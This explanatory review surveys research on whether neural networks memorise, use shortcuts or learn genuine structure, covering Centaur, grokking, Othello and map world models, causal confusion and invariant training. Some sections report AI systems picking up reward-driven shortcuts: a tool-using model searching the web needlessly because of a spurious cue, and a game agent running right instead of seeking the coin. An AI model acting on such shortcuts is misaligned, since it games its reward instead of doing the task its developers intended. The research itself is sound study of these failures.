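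Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, reversed mathematics problems by hiding one of the numbers, supplying the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. For instance, "How many pencils are in 3 boxes of 8?" would become "How many boxes of 8 hold 24 pencils?" They call it answer anchoring when a model still gives the original answer, here 24. Anchoring occurred in 0.2% to 2.9% of responses, depending on the set of problems, when a language model had rewritten the reversed problems in natural wording.

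The rates were generally lower for newer sets of problems, which models are less likely to have seen in training. This is consistent with recall, but the old answer also appears in the reversed question, so a model could have copied it from there. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive, not conclusive.

Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, varied the details of a short common-sense problem without changing its structure or difficulty. A model that worked from the structure should do about equally well on every version, but accuracy varied widely, even for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. Similar control problems ruled out trouble reading the language or the numbers as the cause. These models were therefore sensitive to details that should not matter. This does not show that they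 had memorised particular answers, because an unreliable rule of thumb could also work for some numbers and fail for others.

### The dispute over Centaur

The same question arises for a model that predicts people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model made by further training Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given the instructions for an experiment and a record of what one participant has seen and done so far, Centaur predicts that participant's next choice. It did this better than specialised psychological models, including for participants whose records were not in its training data.

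Critics suspected that Centaur was using patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reported that it could beat specialised models even with no description of the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and replaced the instructions with misleading ones. Centaur was told to output the letter J at every choice, whatever else the text contained. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives this instruction as "Please choose option A". Instead of always predicting J, Centaur kept predicting what people had chosen, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks tested. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two of the four.

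Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also found that it predicted best with the original text, so it was making some use of the rest of the text. They call the fault overfitting, but Centaur also succeeded with new participants, which counts against overfitting in the usual sense, so "shortcut" is a better name for the fault if they are right about the cues.

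It is not clear that Centaur should have obeyed the instruction to press J. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to a reader trying to finish a story about someone else's experiment. In the misleading test, the story is about a person who is told to press J but repeatedly presses other keys, and a good reader would expect that person to keep pressing other keys. The paper uses the comparison to deny that Centaur is a general model of the mind, but the comparison also weakens the test.

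Live Science asked Centaur's authors about the criticism and had received no response when it published. The most detailed evidence since then comes from independent researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same records and removed parts of the text. They measured how much of each model's predictive ability survived:

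$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{cut}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here *k* is the number of options and *L* is the model's average prediction penalty on the cut or full text. Guessing gives a penalty of ln *k*, so *R* is 1 if cutting the text loses nothing and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Text given to the model | Average *R* over 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
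| Vague phrases in place of what participants saw and what resulted | −0.12 |
| Past choices, with only a minimal description of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. But without the details of what participants saw, the models did worse than guessing, so past choices alone can't explain their success across these experiments. The models probably depend on those details less than the negative scores suggest. Phrases such as "a shape" in place of "a small white triangle" are unlike anything in the training records, and the unfamiliar wording may have lowered the scores as well as the missing information.

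Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The predictions hardly changed when the trials were independent, but they did change when each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. A model that had learned the structure of both experiments would behave this way.

How far this extends to new experiments is less certain. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training data. The smaller models also differed much more from one another on new experiments than on familiar ones, and the larger ones did better.

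### When recall and reasoning mix

These tests can show that a model's answers depend more on familiar wording than on the content of a question. They are less useful for finding out how the model reaches an answer, because it may use both recall and reasoning in the same response.

Zhao and colleagues quote a response to a reversed problem whose correct answer was −1. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then produced a false equation that gave 20, the answer to the original problem. A grader who saw only the final number might conclude that the model couldn't do the arithmetic.

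With the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 did the opposite, correctly answering "yes" but using the argument from the original puzzle. It showed that this argument doesn't rule out an island of maroon chameleons, then concluded that such an island must be possible, which doesn't follow. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. A test that scored only the answer would have counted this as a success.

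Reading the model's explanation helps in both cases, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers to the altered riddles also don't show how it reached them. It may never have retrieved the old answers, or it may have retrieved and rejected them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from the activity inside the model.

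## Looking inside a model for the structure

Researchers can record and change any number a network computes, but working out what the numbers represent is difficult. This is easiest on a small task where researchers know in advance what recall and calculation would each look like.

### Addition on a dial

Addition modulo 113 is a task of this kind. It works like ordinary addition, except that the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A network that only memorized its training sums would get all of those roughly 3,800 right and have to guess the other 8,900.

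The trained network got nearly all of the others right too. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights that it represents each number as a rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, turning the hand 100 marks and then another 50 takes it past the top and leaves it at 37, so the wrap-around happens automatically. The network uses five such dials. Adding 1 moves the hand 14 marks on the first, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks on the others.

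If adding 1 moves the hand by *k* marks, the number *a* corresponds to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. If α and β are the angles for *a* and *b*, it combines them using a formula from school trigonometry (and a similar one for the sine):

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

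$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each cosine equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other.

A single dial could in principle pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. On the dial where adding 1 moves the hand 14 marks, an answer that is 8 too high is 112 marks out, one mark short of a full circle, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other dials widen the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

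To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the average penalty by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten patterns of activity that carry the sines and cosines for the five dials, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. A mistaken account would have been unlikely to identify so exactly which parts the network needed.

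### From recall to calculation

The network first memorised the training sums, soon getting 100% of them right while still doing badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then checked when the network had started to use the dials. They removed the five frequencies from its output at each stage of training and measured the effect on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them did no damage. Over the next 8,000, it did more and more, although accuracy on the other sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped in the last stage, as the network lost its memorised answers. The network had therefore built most of the calculation before its test score jumped.

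Weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training, seems to drive grokking. It can favour a shortcut when there are only a few exceptions to memorise. Here it favoured the calculation, because memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than calculating with the dials. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks did not grok on this task.

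Finding the dials also depended on looking for the right pattern. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but the same analysis seemed to show an uninterpretable mixture of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent mixture to the analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few clear frequencies appeared.

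Networks may also solve the same task in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier evidence that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different method of modular addition.

### What a network contains and what it uses

For most tasks, nobody can write down the whole calculation, so researchers often start with a probe, which they train to read some fact from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, just as a classifier may not rely on the ground in a photograph of a cow. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

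In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did both with the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It was never given a board or the rules, but the next move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

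Memorising games could not explain this. The researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on an untrained network with random weights. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so even a random network preserves a good deal of information about the moves. Only the improvement from 26% to 1.7% is evidence of what the network learned.

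The researchers then altered the network's activity until the probe classified one white disc as black. This changes which moves are legal, and the researchers could steer the network's predictions to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the board position to predict moves.

A simpler, linear probe had not worked well, with an error of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network represents a disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so its representation of a black disc changes every turn even if the disc stays black. A linear probe works when the discs are relabelled this way.

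Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports similar evidence from networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Probes could recover the state of the game from the networks' activity, and changing that activity changed the networks' predictions.

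### Street maps from taxi routes

A network can nearly always predict a legal move without knowing anything about the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

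They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognise continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Some learned from the shortest routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points, some from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks. All of them predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

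The last two columns show how often a network still produced a valid route when the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Treats the same position alike | Recognises continuations that tell positions apart | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
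| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Even the random-walk network's map included streets in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks had not learned a coherent map.

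Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. From the network's activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity so that the taxi appeared to be at another intersection, where a different turn would lead to the destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. When they used the pattern for a random intersection as a control, the network chose that turn in only 8% of cases.

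On their account, the network has a map but sometimes loses track of its position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the pattern for the current one is weak, another can become stronger. This happens most often late in a journey when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training but much more common in the tests.

Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is probably still legal.

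Beckmann and colleagues tested the explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share that succeeded despite detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for treating the same position alike from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but the last two scores are still far from perfect, so either the change only partly fixed the problem or something else is also wrong.

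Their defence does not cover the networks trained on shortest routes, in which they could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe found the current intersection more than 90% of the time, but that figure was an average over points along routes, so busy intersections counted for more. The networks did represent the direction of the destination, which is useful on a direct route but does not show which streets exist after a detour.

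### A puzzle one move from the end

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), the physicist and journalist Aatish Bhatia found a similar weakness in a transformer that solves the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia trained it on a million random boards with step-by-step solutions from a conventional program. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the same moves as the program.

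But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, when all it had to do was stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. But every training solution passes through a board one move from the end. Such positions therefore appeared many times in training, but only after a long series of moves, and probably never as starting boards. The network's response to a position depends on how the position was reached. Vafa and colleagues' first test was designed to detect this fault. The failure alone doesn't show whether the network represents the board incorrectly or represents it correctly and chooses the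 wrong move.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two masses that weakens with the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Either description can predict a planet's next position, but only Newton's gives the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which one a transformer learns. They trained it on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

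They reasoned that a learner that has found the laws behind its data should be able to apply them to a related question after seeing only a few examples. So they trained the network further on the forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces badly.

They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

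Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence of that, because a program that searches for patterns in inaccurate predictions may well find a different formula each time. The formulas are much better evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could use.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

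Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics, because over a short time step Δ*t* the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a(r_t)$$

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something equivalent to this acceleration. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

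| Past positions the network can see | How well a linear probe reads the force (R²) | How well it reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer view predicted positions more accurately. The ellipse is a good feature for that task, but it would be the wrong one for predicting what would happen if something pushed the planet off course.

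This result answers only part of the original criticism. Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' main data set has the same sun, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, but in the earlier study the masses varied. Also, the evidence comes from linear probes, which show that the force is present in the network's activity but not that the network uses it.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on Othello could apply what they had learned to new questions. They gave each possible board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked its answers on other games. A network that worked from the board should give the same answer for any two games that led to the same board. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network that had not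 been trained on Othello before scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. This is compatible with the evidence that an Othello network uses the board position, because a network may use the board to predict moves without being able to use it to answer a different question.

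### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Memorising answers and learning one general method are not the only possibilities. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, answer short arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different question and measured how much the answer shifted.

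In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified reproduced 96% of the model's performance on questions it normally got right. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5% of the total. (A neuron here is a single unit whose activity the network computes from its inputs.)

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose some other neurons raise the scores of numbers that end in 8, and others raise the scores of numbers between 140 and 160. No single pattern is enough to give the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number that fits all three.

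Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. That figure depends on their definition of a match, which required only a 60% overlap between the questions that most activated a neuron and those the rule predicted would.

These rules respond to the numbers in the question, which do determine the answer, so they differ from a shortcut like labelling a cow by the grass. But a collection of partial rules, unlike a general method for subtraction, may fail on numbers that too few of the rules cover. The result applies only to models that answer without writing out their steps.

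### Signs of structure where there is none

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and so can methods that highlight the important parts of an input and even some analyses based on interventions.

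In the version they posted on 25 November 2026, Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. They also point out that the data may not always be enough to decide between explanations, however careful the analysis.

Some probes need a stricter control than a random network. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes probes for signs that a model has memorised a text. With shuffled labels, they scored about 0.5, the level expected by chance. But a control for how easily a probe can tell texts apart regardless of memorisation gave scores of about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral 7B. The real results were higher still, so some of the signal came from memorisation, but without the stricter control the researchers would have attributed all of it to that.

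A learner that only memorises can also look as if it is learning general categories. In early 2026, Jian and Manning reported that GPT-2 began distinguishing classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it began distinguishing verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that the model learns abstractions first. A simple program that counted which words follow each verb showed the opposite order.

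Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that such a program can produce either order. Their learner keeps a separate record for every verb and shares nothing between them, so it cannot form a general category. After *n* examples of a verb, it estimates the probability of the next word *t* as

$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where *V* is the number of possible words, here 1,000. The setting *k* controls how cautiously it learns. Every word starts with a probability of 0.001. If *k* is 0.01, seeing a word once raises its probability to about 0.092, but if *k* is 1, it rises only to about 0.002.

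| *k* | Classes of verbs separate first | Individual verbs separate first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

(In the remaining runs, both happened at the same checkpoint or at least one never happened.)

Jian and Manning used different standards to measure when GPT-2 distinguished verbs within a class and when it distinguished the classes themselves. They counted verbs within a class as distinct once the average difference between them passed a fixed size. They counted classes as distinct once verbs consistently differed more from the other class than from their own, however small the differences were. A cautious learner can meet the second standard long before the first. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order of these two events cannot show that it does.

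### How complete an account can be

Even the best explanations cover small parts of what networks do. Explaining how a network does modular addition took a great deal of manual work, though the network had only one layer and one task, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more and larger mechanisms. Beckmann and colleagues could assign 93.5% of the Manhattan network's illegal turns in one test to four kinds of failure, but that network's world has only a few thousand places and fixed rules.

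*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes problems that often arise when researchers study the internal features of large language models. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no clear way to decide which one actually does. In one case, a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

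The researchers want explanations to yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and to hold on inputs unlike those that suggested them. Their example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in the texts they examine, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and they find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to men, or it might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased. Switching it off would change the translation in either case, so to tell which it responds to, they need a sentence about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

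## Whether action, varied data or scale leads a learner to structure

A sentence about a woman who is a doctor separates being a doctor from being a man, two features that went together in every earlier text. A learner could get such cases in several ways. It could produce them by acting, as Pfungst did when he held still. Its developers could collect data in which one feature appears without the other. Or the training data could be large enough to include such cases anyway, along with written explanations of what causes what.

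### Coping with change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent cannot do well under a wide enough range of changes unless it has learned what causes what. An agent here is any program that makes decisions to raise a score. It sees some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and gets its score, U. Then someone changes the surroundings by an intervention, such as fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible:

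$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{agent's policy}]$$

If an agent has zero regret after every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to work out the causal model of everything that affects its score, including the diagram and the probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions give an approximate model, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

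The islands with landing strips show how decisions can reveal a causal model. A forecaster gets one point for correctly predicting whether cargo will reach an island. Someone builds a strip on every island and then blocks all cargo to a share *q* of them, picked at random. The forecaster knows *q* but not which islands are blocked. If cargo would otherwise come to a share *p* of islands with newly built strips, the chance of cargo is (1 − *q*)*p*. The forecaster should predict cargo until this falls to one half, so the value *q*\* at which the prediction switches reveals *p*:

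$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q^*)}$$

In causal model A, where strips bring cargo, the switch comes at 0.375, which gives *p* = 0.8. In causal model B, where the war brings both, *p* is only 0.5, so a good forecaster stops predicting cargo as soon as anyone blocks any of it. A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch a little early or late, so a switch at 0.375 shows only that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84.

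The proof needs several premises. The variables must include every common cause, though the agent doesn't have to observe them all. Some change in the surroundings must alter the best decision. Richens and Everitt also assume that a separate policy is available for each change, as if the agent knew what had changed. And the agent's decision must not affect the surroundings that determine its score. This covers labelling photographs or forecasting cargo, but not driving a car or playing chess. (Richens and colleagues proved a related result for tasks with many steps in *General Agents Need World Models* in 2025.)

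The conclusion fails when the range of changes is narrow. Suppose B is right, and the only thing that changes is how many islands the war reaches. Cargo still comes to 80% of the islands with strips, so "predict cargo wherever there is a strip" remains the best rule however many wars there are, and the forecaster never needs to learn that strips have no effect. Data from one group of islands where people build strips for some other reason would be more informative than data from many more wars.

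The theorem also assumes that the agent already makes decisions with low regret. Richens and Everitt proved the converse too, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions, but neither result shows that an agent will learn such a model by acting.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The program would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

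This is a thought experiment, but some invented numbers show why a learner would rely on the light. An hour of driving at ten pictures a second gives 36,000 pictures. If the driver presses the brake 50 times and releases it 50 times, the rule "do whatever the light shows" is wrong on about 100 pictures. A learner that follows the rule would score 99.7% even though it would never start to brake.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the fault in video games and simulated control tasks by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. To remedy it, they trained one network that could work with any subset of the features, then used a few trials or a few questions to the expert to find the right subset. A trial helps because the imitator's own action determines the light, so the light no longer reflects the expert's judgement.

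The imitator had learned from recordings and acted only afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a program acts during training, and the training makes actions that earn reward more likely. Acting during training doesn't guarantee a useful experiment either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nothing it did in those levels could have shown it the difference, because only the game's designers could move the coin.

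### Searching the web to solve a maths problem

Language models that use tools can make the same mistake when choosing a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually require running code. In each training run, they added a cue, such as a tag mentioning a web index, to either all the factual questions or all the maths problems. The cue has no bearing on whether a particular question needs a search.

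They then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue. This is an invariance test of the choice of tool:

$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{same problem without cue})$$

The table shows how often the model searched the web. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and DeepMath is harder.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without |
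|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag mentioning a web index | 40.1% | 0.9% | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 21.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 9.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 1.7% |

For models trained without a cue, adding one raised the search rate by no more than 1.8 points.

The needless searches could easily go unnoticed because accuracy changed little. With the web-index tag, the model searched on 40% of the school problems, and its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the tag. Rewarding the final answer does little to discourage needless searches if the model can ignore the results.

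When cues that suggested programming were added to the maths problems, the model did not develop a similar habit of running code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this with its uneven progress during training, when its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths problems. They conclude that shortcuts form around tools the model has learned to use well.

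"Progress on the task" may be a better description of this than "competence", because the model already solved about 90% of the school problems before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies a rewarded action, so a cue has little chance of becoming linked to tool use if training isn't changing how the model uses the tool. Two kinds of task are also too few to establish a general rule.

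The meaning of the cue mattered as well. When Yang and colleagues put the programming cues on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Reward alone therefore does not explain why the web-index tag became linked to searching. A language model has probably read many texts in which such a tag goes with looking something up, and training built on that association.

The remedy uses another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducts half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on the school problems with the web-index tag rose to 92.8%. But the judge's instructions state the principle that the first model had failed to learn, so that model did not discover it through action.

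### Looking for what stays the same

If an agent can't create the decisive cases itself, its developers may be able to supply them. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training sets collected under different circumstances and looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them.

Suppose a network first turns an input into a set of features, Φ, and then applies a final rule, *w*, to those features. If $R^e$ is the average penalty in training set *e*, the aim is

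$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ over all } w', \text{ for every } e$$

The same final rule has to be the best possible in every training set. In the coloured digits, the best weight on colour, in log-odds, is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 where colour matches 90% of the labels and ln 4 ≈ 1.4 where it matches 80%, so no single weight on colour is best in both sets. The best weight on shape is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in both.

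The exact problem is too hard to solve when the learner is a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a penalty that grows when a small change to the final rule would lower the error in one of the training sets. Their network scored 66.9% on the test digits, compared with 17% for ordinary training and 75% for a rule that uses only shape.

The method needs training sets in which the strength of the misleading correlation differs. If colour had matched 90% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as shape. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that, in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more training sets than independent spurious features. They also showed that, when the relationships are curved, it can fail badly on test data that differ enough from the training data.

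### Protecting the worst group

Group-robust training doesn't try to find stable features. It uses examples that people have already sorted into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimises the penalty in whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

In practice, the program raises the weight of a group whenever the model does badly on it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that this alone was not enough for large networks, which can memorise every training example. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, no group does badly enough to have its weight raised. When they also put a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds reached 84.6%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3%, so preventing memorisation was not enough on its own either.

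A simpler method retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the features into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network on the waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%.

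The network must therefore have learned features of the birds that it was not using properly. A model that gives a wrong answer because it relies on the background may still represent the bird. But a new last layer can't use a feature that the rest of the network never learned, so the method might not help with Shah and colleagues' artificial images, where networks seemed to ignore the complex feature completely.

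Both methods, like worst-group accuracy itself, can be used only after someone has identified the salient feature. A developer who could identify every possible shortcut would already have solved much of the problem.

### When ordinary training does as well

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to cope with new circumstances. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on some parts of each of seven image collections and tested them on the part left out. They gave every method the same network, the same range of settings and the same number of attempts to find good settings.

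Ordinary training averaged 66.6% and invariant risk minimisation 65.4%. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. Much of the earlier advantage of special methods seems to have come from comparing them with less carefully tuned ordinary training.

Results on the coloured digits depend heavily on tuning. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data like the training data, invariant risk minimisation scored 52.0% and ordinary training scored 51.5%. When they used data from the test circumstances instead, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. A developer who already has data from the new circumstances can use it to pick a method that ignores colour, but without such data, settings that favour colour look better.

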